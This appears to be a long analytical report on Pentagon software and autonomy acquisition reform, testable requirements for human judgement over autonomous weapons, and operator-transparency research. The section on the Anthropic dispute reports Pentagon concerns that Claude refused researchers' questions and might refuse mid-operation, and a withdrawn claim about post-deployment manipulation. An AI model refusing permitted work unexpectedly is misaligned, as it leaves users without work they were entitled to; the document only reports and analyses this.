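JD Supra's *DOD Mandates Use of Software Acquisition Pathway for Software Development Procurements* reports that the Pentagon made the Software Acquisition Pathway compulsory for software development in 2025. The pathway remains the preferred route for buying software under the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September. Programmes that use it must still have user agreements and value assessments, and the instruction calls for regular contact with representative users through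 interviews, workshops and usability tests. It also requires human-centred design in line with DoDI 5000.95, so human-systems integration is still required after the end of JCIDS, at least formally.

The best-known addition requires teams to list AI models, versions and significant datasets in the package of evidence that now accompanies their software. Read literally, the clause covers only AI used "to generate or test software". It would apply to a coding assistant that wrote part of the tablet's display, but perhaps not to the munition's tank-recognition model.

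The recognition model falls under a separate clause on "AI-enabled" capabilities. Programmes must set measurable benchmarks for each capability, check them before deployment and keep monitoring them in use. This is useful, but a programme could choose benchmarks that test only the model, such as the share of tanks it recognises, and none that involve an operator. A person must also review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, which ought to include the abort command.

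The instruction does not apply to software that the department funds as research or prototyping until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. This exclusion matters for autonomous weapons because many of them start as prototypes, and during that stage a small company may decide most of what the operator will see.

### Project Agincourt

Hegseth wants to bring operators in earlier. On 30 September 2026 he launched Project Agincourt to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. He had set up the office that leads it in June, when he signed the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). Its head is Owen West, a former Marine who had been running the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. His deputy, Max Strasiser, is a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer who has led the development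 of unmanned systems. Enlisted personnel rarely have so much influence over what the department buys.

Under what Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition", operators work directly with companies, and decisions and money move closer to front-line units. In a 19 October letter reported by MeriTalk, West and Strasiser wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the department expands and which it cuts. Regional commanders would choose their own mix of equipment because needs differ between the Pacific and Europe. The letter gave no start date for operational testing.

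If funding does depend on the units' verdicts, operators will have more influence than a user agreement gives them. A company that can ignore an interview will take notice when crews keep choosing a competitor's drone. It is still unclear whose verdict counts, because a commander who wants many cheap drones and an operator who wants one she can understand may rank the same products differently.

Project Agincourt is due to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department planned to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December and to nominate a commander by 7 January. West and Strasiser wrote that the secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

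The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with its own authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review. This would shorten the path from a failed test to a repair. It could also put the testers under a commander whose success depends on fielding the weapons they test.

On 1 October, the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and breaching systems by fiscal year 2028, which leaves two years at most. He also called for larger career fields in robotics. In time, these should produce operators who have used several generations of a system and can say from experience what the next one needs.

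### The counter-drone memorandum

Hegseth's September memo on anti-drone weapons also aims to speed up approvals. He asked for legal reviews within about ten days and barred the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. According to ExecutiveGov, officials are to issue interim approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, so that operators can start work while others finish the paperwork. A request that gets no answer within 30 days goes to the secretary's front office.

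There are good reasons for the directive. Drones already fly over American bases, and a crew waiting for a radio licence cannot stop them. The spokesman for the department's counter-drone task force told Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, that the memo treats "administrative delay as risk". That is fair, since delay can get people killed. Most targets of counter-drone weapons are machines, so a mistake is less likely to be a direct attack on a person than a mistake with a munition that hunts vehicles.

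However, the memo gives reviewers an incentive to approve. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force, but there is no similar duty in the published accounts for one who approves. The ban on repeated reviews also relies on somebody noticing that the context of use has changed. An interceptor that is safe over a desert base might drop debris on a road if it is used beside an airport, where its crew would also need to see civilian air traffic. The services decide whether such a change is material, and they are under pressure to say that it isn't.

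### Can fast iteration replace written requirements?

An essay from the Hudson Institute (2025) under the name of Shyam Sankar, an executive at Palantir, welcomed the end of JCIDS and recalled that two analysts, Bill Greenwalt and Dan Patt, had advised the new administration to "burn it down". Palantir sells software to the Pentagon, so it stands to gain from quicker purchases. In a similar spirit, Hegseth's AI memo of January 2026 calls for rapid iteration in which failure speeds up learning, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics.

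The argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can describe in advance everything that users will need from a new kind of machine.
2. By the time officials have approved a long description, the enemy and the technology have changed.
3. Operators who try an early version find out what they need.
4. Developers can act on those findings quickly and cheaply.
5. The needs that show up in trials and in combat include all the ones that matter.

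If all five are true, a short statement of needs and repeated trials can replace a long written requirement.

The first argument is well founded, which is why prototypes are worth building. The second is strong for small drones, as Ukraine found when it began buying them based on feedback from the front, but weaker for a warship that will serve for 30 years. The third holds for problems that come up often, such as a warning in the wrong corner of the screen, which every crew will soon complain about.

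The fourth depends on what needs changing. A developer can move the warning overnight but cannot use an update to add a radio receiver to a munition built without one. Frequent changes also make more work for operators, who must relearn the controls, and for testers, whose results may no longer apply to the current version.

The fifth premise is the most important and the weakest. For example, a munition needs to refuse a wrong target, such as a tractor that looks like a rocket launcher from above. If this situation arises once in 200 engagements, a unit that tries the munition 30 times has an 86% chance of never meeting it. The unit would need about 600 engagements for a 95% chance of meeting it even once, and one case is hardly enough to design a fix. The chance is even lower on a military range, because safety staff keep farmers and their tractors away.

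A competition might even reward the wrong product. For example, in an exercise with 50 real launchers, one munition might attack anything of roughly the right shape and destroy 47, while another asks its operator in doubtful cases and destroys 43. If the department buys whichever performs better in exercises, it will choose the first. The results would look very different if the organisers had added ten tractors, because the first munition might have hit six of them and the second only one.

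Combat does not reliably correct this. An operator whose munition fails to attack a launcher finds out at once, perhaps because the launcher fires at her. If the munition destroys a tractor, she may never find out whether the driver was a civilian. Complaints about excessive caution will therefore reach the developer sooner than complaints about wrong targets, and each new version may be slightly more likely to attack.

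Defenders of iteration rightly point out that the old documents guaranteed nothing either, since JCIDS could approve a munition without any mention of tractors. They are also right that thousands of hours of use will reveal rare situations that no requirements writer would have imagined. But even a short written requirement can force testers to stage an event that would not otherwise occur. A single page could list the failures that no new release may make more common, and testers could put a few tractors on the range in every round. The software pathway already has a place for such a page, because programmes for embedded software must include a safety-critical risk assessment in their test strategy.

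The case for speed therefore supports shorter written requirements and more trials with operators, but it does not support relying on trials to find rare and serious errors. When JCIDS ended, a service official quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025) welcomed the extra speed and then asked, "Are we moving faster in the right direction?" The military cannot answer that question with an exercise that includes no wrong targets.

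British procedure has a step that could catch the tractor problem earlier. The Ministry of Defence's human-factors policy and standard, JSP 912 and Def Stan 00-251, provide for an early human factors analysis, in which specialists look for problems such as overload or confusion before the design is fixed. Because they work through tasks on paper, they can consider events that a trial would rarely produce. The ministry also traditionally separates a user requirements document, which sets out what users need to achieve, from a system requirements document, which sets out what the equipment must do, though headquarters staff usually write the user requirements. In 2024 Britain made "spiral development" its default approach. Units receive an early version that later releases improve, so Britain faces the same temptation to let trials decide everything.

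### Contract terms and the Anthropic dispute

Suppliers can also set requirements by limiting in a contract how the customer may use a product. In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. They later disagreed about its limits. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

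The talks failed, and on 3 March 2026 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which barred its products from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department.

The Pentagon's main argument is about reliability. Officials pointed to an agency where Claude had declined to help researchers with their questions, and to a possible operation that Anthropic had said would break its terms of use. They feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The underlying issue is authority, since the government already has laws and a directive on autonomous weapons and does not want a supplier to add its own rules.

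Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, exceeded the department's powers and punished the company for its public statements. It also argued that the law required a finding of malice, which Hegseth had not made. Anthropic had later resolved the refusals cited in the government's evidence, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment.

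Seventeen former national security officials filed in support of Anthropic in October. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced the decision four days before he made the formal determination, and warned that companies could not keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to exclusion (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

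In August a federal court in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the second law requires only a reasonable concern about risk, while the dissenting judge thought that it too requires malice. Varona (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. By 10 November a think tank aligned with Trump had filed a brief against a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). In mid-November the designation still stood and the request was apparently pending.

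Anthropic's condition on weapons is imprecise as a requirement. If "fully autonomous" means the same as "autonomous" in the American directive, Claude could still help a semi-autonomous weapon find and prioritise targets, as long as a person selected them. Tests on a range also could not show whether the department was complying with the condition. Anthropic would need to know how the department was using the model, and a supplier may see very little of what happens on a classified network.

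The Pentagon's worry about refusals can be turned into a testable requirement that would benefit operators. An analyst checking strike coordinates should not discover halfway through that her software will not continue. The department and a supplier could agree in advance on what the model will refuse, test it on several hundred realistic tasks and count the unexpected refusals. This requirement is compatible with a ban on autonomous weapons, since planners can plan for refusals they know about.

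The former officials' warning also matters for operators. A supplier often knows better than its customer where a model fails, and some of those failures are too rare to appear in a few weeks of trials. A company that expects to lose its contracts for insisting on a limit has a reason to keep quiet about them.

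## Turning human judgement into requirements that can be tested

Before a contractor can prove that it has delivered the "appropriate human judgement" a programme office asks for, someone has to work out what a person needs in order to judge and how a tester could tell that she has it. Researchers at defence laboratories, institutes and universities have proposed several ways to do this. They agree with each other more than diplomats do, but they mostly leave others to set the numerical values.

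### Six conditions with blanks to fill in

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, comes closest to providing usable requirements. It builds on the work of NATO research groups that divided human control into six conditions. NATO researchers then turned each condition into sample requirements for what a system "SHALL" do, with square brackets where a project has to supply a measurable value.

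The table applies the six conditions to the loitering munition with the two-second abort command. All the figures are invented.

| What the person needs | A requirement for the munition | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to choose | Until the last chance to abort, the operator can attack, wait, switch targets or give up the mission | Try every option in a simulator, including late in the attack |
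| Power to change what the system does | She can limit area, duration and target type before launch, and abort in flight | Present targets just outside each limit |
| Time | She has at least 10 seconds between the first sign of a problem and her last chance to abort | Measure the interval at different speeds and angles |
| Understanding of the situation | Operators notice people approaching the target in 95% of trials | Stage approaches without announcing them |
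| Understanding of the system | Operators know what the munition is tracking and whether the link works | Pause the simulator and ask |
| Ability to predict | Operators foresee the munition's next action in 90% of unfamiliar scenes | Record their predictions before showing the result |

In the NATO version, the entry for time is "[sufficient time]". This placeholder hides the same disagreement as the word "appropriate" does in American policy. It is still an improvement, because the missing value is hard to overlook, and once somebody has filled in "10 seconds", a reviewer can ask why it isn't 20.

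A munition could pass six separate tests and still leave its operator too little time to respond. Ten seconds may be enough to notice a family walking up to the target, or to decide what to do about them, but not both. The NATO wording on time guards against this by covering the whole sequence of understanding, predicting, deciding and acting. A good acceptance test would cover the same sequence by staging an unannounced change and measuring the time from its first visible sign until the munition turns away.

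The sample requirements also refer to "appropriately trained" people, which lets the programme choose who takes the test. The American directive leaves a similar choice to the programme for the demonstration before fielding.

Boardman and McNeish also discuss "nominal human control", in which an organisation puts a person into a system mainly to satisfy a policy. The person has too little time, understanding or power to affect what happens, but may be blamed for it. Testers can use the six conditions to detect nominal control. For example, if operators cannot notice a staged problem before the last chance to abort, their control is nominal.

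### Limits on the weapon, the surroundings and the interaction

In a joint project, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC started from the attack instead of the person. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) sort the available controls into three kinds in the project's report, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, and expect armed forces to combine them.

Limits on the weapon are the easiest to put in a contract. They cover the type of target, the area, duration and effects of an attack, and what the weapon does when it malfunctions or strays outside its limits. Testers can check most of them without an operator, for example by jamming satellite navigation as a munition nears the edge of its permitted area and seeing whether it turns back.

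Limits on the surroundings are mostly the responsibility of the force that uses the weapon. A navy can declare an exclusion zone, and an army can put up fences and warning signs. A unit might be required to keep civilian traffic out of the area for the whole mission and to find out within a minute if someone gets in. A manufacturer cannot meet that requirement, so both the contract and the operations manual may omit it. Boulanin and colleagues also note that signs and fences around minefields failed to reduce the danger to civilians, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines.

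The third kind of control is supervision, in which a person watches the weapon and can intervene. Boulanin and colleagues point out that a weapon is effectively autonomous if its user rubber-stamps its choices, so even requiring approval of every attack, seemingly the strictest form of supervision, may not ensure control. A programme can test for this, for example by mixing 10 wrong targets into 200 realistic proposals and counting how many of the wrong targets the operators reject.

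Supervision also depends on having enough people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of humans a team of robots needs: one for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. Six munitions with one payload each would need 13 people. Few armies would accept this, since much of the appeal of autonomy is that it requires fewer people. The formula is probably best used to place the burden of proof on the programme, so that one that wants a single operator to watch six munitions has to show in trials that one is enough.

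An enemy can end supervision by jamming the link, but a time limit stored in the munition still works. Boulanin and colleagues therefore call for stricter limits on the weapon where supervision may fail. A requirement can make the limits tighten automatically when the link is lost. For example, the munition may search for an hour while the link holds but must stop searching five minutes after losing it.

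### What to ask of an interface

Operators supervise a weapon through its interface. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas (2022) repeatedly points out the limits of what an interface can do. Operators who have watched an uneventful screen for hours find it hard to make sense of a sudden crisis, however good the screen is. Puscas also worries that people will take the American standard of "readily understandable" to mean simple. One expert she interviewed said that the colour and size of the text matter but are "not the place to start".

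Operators may have a better idea of where to start. In studies of reconnaissance drones that Puscas describes, operators wanted to "fly the camera", meaning that they wanted to point it at the right place without having to think about the aircraft's roll and pitch. An engineer who asked them only how to improve the flight controls would have improved controls they preferred not to use.

A transparency requirement should cover more than the system's confidence. Puscas asks what an operator should do when the screen gives an 87% probability that an object is a legitimate target. If the figure is accurate, 13 in 100 such objects are something else, and the operator doesn't know whether those 13 are inflatable decoys, which would waste a munition, or school buses. The display should also name the most likely alternative and show the part of the image that suggests it. Testers should check whether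 objects marked 87% are targets 87% of the time.

Puscas notes that explanations can add to an operator's workload in intense combat. So the programme could put the full explanation in the planning and debriefing software, and show only what the operator can use in the next ten seconds on the attack screen.

In coactive design, developed by Matthew Johnson and colleagues, designers go through a task that a person and a machine do together and ask what each needs from the other. Puscas reports that Johnson and colleagues look for three properties in the machine: it should be observable, so that the operator can see its status; predictable, so that she can anticipate its behaviour; and directable, so that she can influence it.

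For example, suppose the operator must confirm a target before the munition dives, and she needs a clear image to do so. A designer who considers the joint task will notice that the image has to arrive before she can confirm, which a designer who specifies the camera and the button separately may miss. The requirement then becomes that the operator receives a usable image at least 10 seconds before the deadline for her answer, and that the munition keeps circling if she does not give one.

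These properties help early in a programme because engineers can check some of them before they have any trained operators. Unlike the NATO conditions, however, they describe the machine rather than its operator, who may be looking at another munition even when this one displays its status perfectly.

### Keeping the requirement alive after delivery

A requirement can also fail because knowledge gets lost between the people who build a weapon and those who use it. In *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues treat human agency as a concern throughout a system's life and argue that general principles must now become practical instructions. In a statement to a UN meeting, Bode (2026) called for records that carry knowledge, concerns and risks along the chain of command, and for feedback between the stages of a system's life. A related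 guide, the Center for War Studies' *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (2025), extends that feedback to users and developers after a system enters service.

A weakness found in testing can produce a demanding requirement. Suppose a test engineer finds that a munition confuses tractors with rocket launchers at dusk. The requirement would be that the planning software warns any officer who plans a mission over farmland at that hour. An auditor could test the whole chain from engineer to officer by picking a weakness from the test records and asking an officer in a unit whether she knows about it.

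Boardman and McNeish want similar checks to continue in service, especially after developers retrain a model or a unit takes the system somewhere new. They leave two problems open. Commanders may have to reassess human control quickly during an operation, and control may disappear when systems that each passed their own test work together. For example, one program might label a vehicle as hostile and pass the label to a munition, whose operator assumes that someone has checked it. Each interface may be clear, but neither shows the operator that software produced the label.

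### Four incoming objects and 32 seconds

How long an operator has to decide often depends on equipment that people don't usually consider part of her interface. As in the earlier missile example, an object detected 20 kilometres from a ship and approaching at 300 metres a second would reach it in about 67 seconds. The ship's system takes 15 seconds to classify the object, and an interceptor takes 20 seconds to reach it, which leaves the officer in charge about 32 seconds to decide whether to fire. If four objects arrive together and she considers them in turn, she has about 8 seconds for each.

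Even this is optimistic, because it allows the interceptor to meet the object at the ship's side. The table shows the effect of a safer distance and some possible improvements, each compared with the original case.

| Change | Seconds for all decisions | Seconds per object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 8 |
| Interceptors must hit at least 3 km from the ship | 22 | 5 |
| Software classifies the objects in 10 seconds | 37 | 9 |
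| A second officer takes two of the objects | 32 | 16 |
| The radar detects objects at 40 km | 98 | 25 |

The interface can help the officer use her time well, even though it can't give her much more of it. Suppose three of the objects look like missiles and the fourth is transmitting a civilian identification signal. A screen that put the fourth at the top would let her spend 20 seconds on it and 4 on each of the others. A screen that listed them by distance might put it last. To test this, the navy could include one airliner in a simulated raid and measure how often crews hold fire on it.

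The longer-range radar helps her judgement more than any of the other changes, provided the software can also classify objects at that distance. Whoever writes the requirements for human judgement should therefore have a say in choosing the radar as well as the screen.

With eight objects, the original system leaves 4 seconds for each, and rearranging the screen will not make that comfortable. When people cannot keep up, Boulanin and colleagues recommend stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings. The navy could close the airspace and let the system fire on its own only at low, fast objects heading for the ship. Speed alone would be a poor filter because an airliner cruises at about 250 metres a second. The requirement should also state the number of objects at which the system stops waiting for approval, and the crew should know before the raid that this will happen.

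### Ten vehicles that look like targets

In the second example, the number of opportunities for a mistake is a bigger problem than time. A drone with several small missiles searches an area for rocket launchers. The area also contains 10 civilian vehicles that look like launchers from above. The drone has a 2% chance of wrongly attacking each one, independently of the others. The chance that it attacks none of them is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one wrong attack is about 18%. If the commander picks an area with only 2 lookalikes, that chance falls to about 4%.

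An operator who reviews each proposed attack could also reduce the risk. If she catches half of the wrong ones, the chance of at least one getting through in the larger area falls from 18% to just under 10%. To match the effect of the smaller area, she would have to catch about 80% of them. That may be possible with a clear image and enough time, but if the enemy jams the link she will catch none, while the limit on area doesn't depend on the link. Using both, with an operator who catches 80%, brings the chance below 1%.

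The limit also makes the weapon easier to test. Suppose the army wants no more than a 1% chance of a wrong attack per mission, without relying on an operator. With 10 lookalikes, the drone may wrongly attack each one no more than about 0.1% of the time. For testers to be 95% confident of this, the drone would have to face roughly 3,000 lookalikes without attacking any. With 2 lookalikes, the permitted rate is about 0.5%, and 600 would be enough.

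However, a smaller search area reduces the number of mistakes per launcher destroyed only if the commander knows where launchers are common and lookalikes are rare. If the two are evenly mixed across the countryside, an area with a fifth of the lookalikes also has a fifth of the launchers. A commander who wants to destroy all the launchers will then have to search five such areas, which brings the total risk back to 18%. A requirement for a small search area therefore depends on a second requirement, that the planner has recent information about civilian vehicles. In a related point, Boulanin and colleagues express particular concern about target profiles that fit civilian vehicles, unless the user can reliably keep such vehicles out of the area.

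The assumption that errors are independent also matters, because all 10 vehicles may be the same model of tractor, and the software may recognise either all of them or none. In that extreme case, the chance of any wrong attack would be only 2%, but if the drone made one, it would go on to attack every tractor until it ran out of missiles. A better screen might help the operator see the pattern after the first mistake. Requiring the drone to ask again after each attack would stop the second one even if she missed the pattern.

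### Can a commander judge in advance?

Limits on use work because somebody chose them sensibly before launch. Some researchers go further and argue that a careful decision made beforehand can replace judgement at the moment of attack. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) makes this case for situations where live supervision works badly because one person has to oversee many machines, because the machines act too fast for her, or because they act so slowly that she stops paying attention, as when an uncrewed vessel spends weeks crossing an empty ocean.

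Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes an "advance control directive". It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they lost the ability to decide. A commander would similarly work out with experts, without time pressure, what an autonomous system may do. The commander would practise in simulations that slow down a missile defence system or speed up a long ocean patrol. In Devitt's terms, the commander would have meaningful command of the system even without constant, direct control. Devitt leaves the particular rules to each deployment.

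The argument needs four premises, and the case for them gets weaker as it goes on.

*People can be responsible for what they authorise in advance.* Devitt says that this requires a commander to act freely, know enough about the likely consequences and be capable of the task. This seems right, and the officer who launched the radar-hunting munition after studying the area met these conditions. The medical comparison is weaker, because a patient consents to risks to her own body, while the civilians near a target haven't consented to anything. Devitt replies to a similar worry that commanders also take risks, including legal responsibility and lasting moral distress. Those risks give a commander a reason to be careful, but they don't amount to anyone else's consent. The premise still holds, because no attack has the consent of the people it endangers, whether the commander judges early or late.

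*The commander can foresee the situations that matter.* Devitt provides some of the best evidence against her own proposal. She cites research that found advance care directives often fail to influence the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and no conversation can cover every combination of events. She tells militaries to take this seriously, and answers that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, which leaves less to foresee. This is convincing for a ship's defences, where the main cases would fit on a page, but much less so for a drone in a town. Devitt also argues that a commander who received only part of the relevant information has not made a free decision. The commander's signature would therefore mean much less if she never received the note about tractors at dusk.

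Controlling a weapon through a commander's directive assumes that the weapon will do what she meant. Unlike a doctor, who can ask a patient's family what the patient had in mind, the weapon can only apply the conditions stored in it. Devitt counts it as an advantage that an autonomous system cannot revise the agreement or depart from it. This does make the system more predictable, but it also means that the weapon cannot recognise when an order no longer makes sense, as a good subordinate would. The army could at least test the assumption by showing a commander 50 simulated scenes, asking which targets she would want the weapon to attack under her directive, and comparing her answers with what the weapon does.

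*The facts she relied on will still be true when the weapon attacks, or something will detect the change and stop it.* This is the premise most likely to fail. Boulanin and colleagues consider it fundamental to the lawfulness of an attack that the user's assumptions still hold. In his summary of the 2020 Geneva talks, which Puscas reprints, the chair recorded a similar concern that human judgement has to be reasonably close in time to an attack to remain valid.

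### A tank formation that scatters

The drone swarm in Just Security's hypothetical case is a good test of this premise. Suppose the commander authorised the attack when 12 tanks stood in a one-square-kilometre field with no civilians nearby, and the tanks scattered during the 20 minutes before the swarm arrived.

At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could be up to 10 kilometres away in any direction, so the swarm would have to search a circle of more than 300 square kilometres. If there is one lookalike vehicle per 10 square kilometres, the swarm will come across about 31. With the 2% error rate from the earlier example, the chance of at least one wrong attack is almost 50%.

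Problems can also arise when the software identifies a tank correctly. One of the tanks may have stopped next to a clinic. The commander decided that the attack was acceptable because the field was empty, and she made no decision about the clinic. The crew of another tank may be trying to surrender.

Defenders of advance judgement can reply that limits on time and area contain the change. The arithmetic supports this, because the area the tanks can reach grows with the square of the time, so a quarter of the time gives a sixteenth of the area. If the swarm arrives after 5 minutes instead of 20, the tanks can have travelled at most 2.5 kilometres, and the circle covers about 20 square kilometres. It would contain 2 lookalikes, and the chance of a wrong attack would be about 4%.

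The commander could be stricter still and confine the swarm to the original field. The swarm would then find the field empty and return. This would protect the people near the clinic by cancelling an attack that her judgement no longer supported, but it would not keep that judgement valid, and the tanks would escape. Armies that adopt this approach have to accept many cancelled missions. After a few, a commander will be tempted to write 40 minutes and a wider area into the next directive, so the army should also specify who may widen the limits and on what evidence.

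A compromise would let the swarm follow the formation for up to 2 kilometres if at least 8 of the 12 tanks stay together, and require it to ask for new approval otherwise. Engineers could build and test this, since software can measure the spacing between vehicles. Some lawyers and engineers expect better technology to reduce how much control users need during an attack. Boulanin and colleagues report that others think the law requires people to make these judgements however good the technology becomes. The tank example gives some support to both views, because software can probably detect that a formation has broken up, but it is much harder to write a testable rule for when the danger to a clinic is too great to justify attacking one tank.

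Limits on time and area also don't stop the situation from changing within them. An ambulance can drive into the field in one minute, so the right limit depends on which of the commander's assumptions is likely to fail first. A warship at sea will still be a warship in six hours and a field might stay empty for ten minutes, but a soldier can surrender in a second, and no useful time limit is that short. Boulanin and colleagues therefore expect weapons that target people to need human supervision or direct control, probably in all circumstances, while some weapons that target objects might operate without it in narrow conditions.

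Relying on advance judgement alone also creates a perverse incentive. The laws of war require users to do everything feasible to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. If the swarm sends nothing back, its commander will learn very little that could show the attack should be cancelled, so an army could avoid this duty by buying such a weapon. Requiring the swarm to keep reporting while the link allows, or another drone to watch the field, would prevent this.

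Advance judgement can therefore replace live judgement when a ship defends itself in closed airspace against objects that are almost certainly missiles. In most attacks on land, it usefully supplements supervision but cannot replace it. Boulanin and colleagues say that involvement at earlier stages cannot replace controls at the point of use. They may disagree with Devitt less than it seems, since the limits a commander sets for a particular attack are controls at the point of use.

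A directive like this would be easier to test if it listed the assumptions behind it. For the swarm, it might record that the tanks are together, that the field contains no civilians and that no friendly troops are within 3 kilometres. Each entry would need an expiry time and a named person or sensor to check it. If an entry expired unchecked, the swarm would turn back.

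## Experiments on what transparency does for operators

A requirement that operators know what a munition is tracking assumes that people decide better when they can see more. Researchers test this by giving volunteers imperfect software with different amounts of on-screen explanation. They count how often people follow the software when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The results are fairly encouraging when the software makes a proposal and a person accepts or rejects it. They are much less clear for people who only monitor a machine, and in one US Army experiment, adding a single detail to a good explanation removed most of its benefit.

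### What, why and what next

Much of the military research uses a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes the model, which sets out three levels of information that a screen should show about an "agent", a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing and intends to do. Level 2 covers its reasons, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is.

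The levels follow the three parts of situation awareness in the engineer Mica Endsley's theory, in which each part depends on the one before. A screen can skip a level, and Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result.

Suppose a boat is approaching a naval base and the software recommends sending a drone to look at it, but not the nearest one. The table uses design ideas that Chen and colleagues collected for an interface that lets one person supervise many vehicles.

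| Level | Question | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the system doing? | The chosen drone's route as a dashed line on a map, its fuel, and the goal of the mission |
| 2 | Why? | Larger icons for drones that would arrive sooner, and faded icons for drones that lack the right sensor |
| 3 | What does it expect, and how sure is it? | The arrival time, the chance of success, a wide band where the route is uncertain, and a red mark beside an old weather report |

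With only Level 1 information, the operator sees that the software did not choose the nearest drone, and she may overrule the choice. The Level 2 icons show her that the nearest drone would arrive first but could not identify the boat. At Level 3 she learns that the plan relies on an old weather report, which is useful if she has a newer one.

Uncertainty is the hardest part to display. Chen and colleagues note that an increase from 95% to 99% looks slight, while the same change expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks fivefold. They suggest using ranges and graphics instead of bare numbers. They also advise designers of military systems to present the chance of success rather than failure, because people take more risks to avoid a loss. That advice suits supply convoys better than weapons, because a 95% chance of hitting the launcher may also mean a 5% chance of hitting something else,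 and an operator needs to see that risk when deciding whether to abort.

### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the software is in the situation at hand. More trust is not the aim. Chen and colleagues point out that a clear view of unreliable software should make people trust it less. They judge calibration by what operators do with each recommendation:

| The recommendation is | The operator | Result |
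|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Correct acceptance |
| Right | Overrides it | Distrust |
| Wrong | Overrides it and chooses well | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Overtrust |
| Wrong | Overrides it and chooses badly | Error |

Experimenters need to report correct acceptances and correct rejections separately, because a single score can hide an operator's complete lack of judgement. Suppose software makes 18 recommendations, 12 right and 6 wrong, and four operators respond to them.

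| Operator | Correct acceptances (of 12) | Correct rejections (of 6) | Total (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Rejects a third at random | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Checks each one | 11 | 5 | 16 |

If the software's recommendations are right 67% of the time, an operator who accepts them all scores 67% without reading the screen. An operator who rejects a third of them at random matches her acceptance rate to the software's reliability but scores lower. An army therefore cannot tell from the acceptance rate whether its operators' trust is calibrated. It has to know which recommendations were wrong, which is much easier to find out in a simulator than in a war.

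### Choosing between two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues asked volunteers to use several unmanned vehicles to defend a base. For each mission, the software offered a preferred plan and a backup. The preferred plan was wrong in three of the eight missions because the software lacked information that the participant had, such as what the commander wanted. Each participant used three versions of the screen. The first showed the basic plan, the second added the reasoning, and the third also showed the expected results and their uncertainty.

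As the screen showed more information, participants accepted more of the right plans and rejected more of the wrong ones. They took no longer to answer, and their workload did not increase. By contrast, earlier researchers had found that transparency improved decisions but required more time and effort.

Trust also rose with transparency, but this was not in itself an improvement, because the software was wrong equally often whichever screen people used. The increase in correct rejections is better evidence that transparency helped, since people who had merely come to like the software would have rejected fewer of its plans.

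*Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), by Stowers and colleagues, describes tests of a similar interface, including a focus group and an experiment. Participants seemed to find the interface less usable when it showed uncertainty, but they performed better and used its key parts more. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), by Chen, Barnes and colleagues including Stowers, adding uncertainty did not increase trust further. A programme office that relied on a focus group might therefore have removed the part of the display that helped, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask soldiers what they would like to see.

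In all these experiments, each fuller screen contained everything on the simpler one, so it is unclear whether the expected results would have helped as much without the reasons. This matters for an officer who has eight seconds for each incoming object and may not have time to read both.

### An extra detail that made things worse

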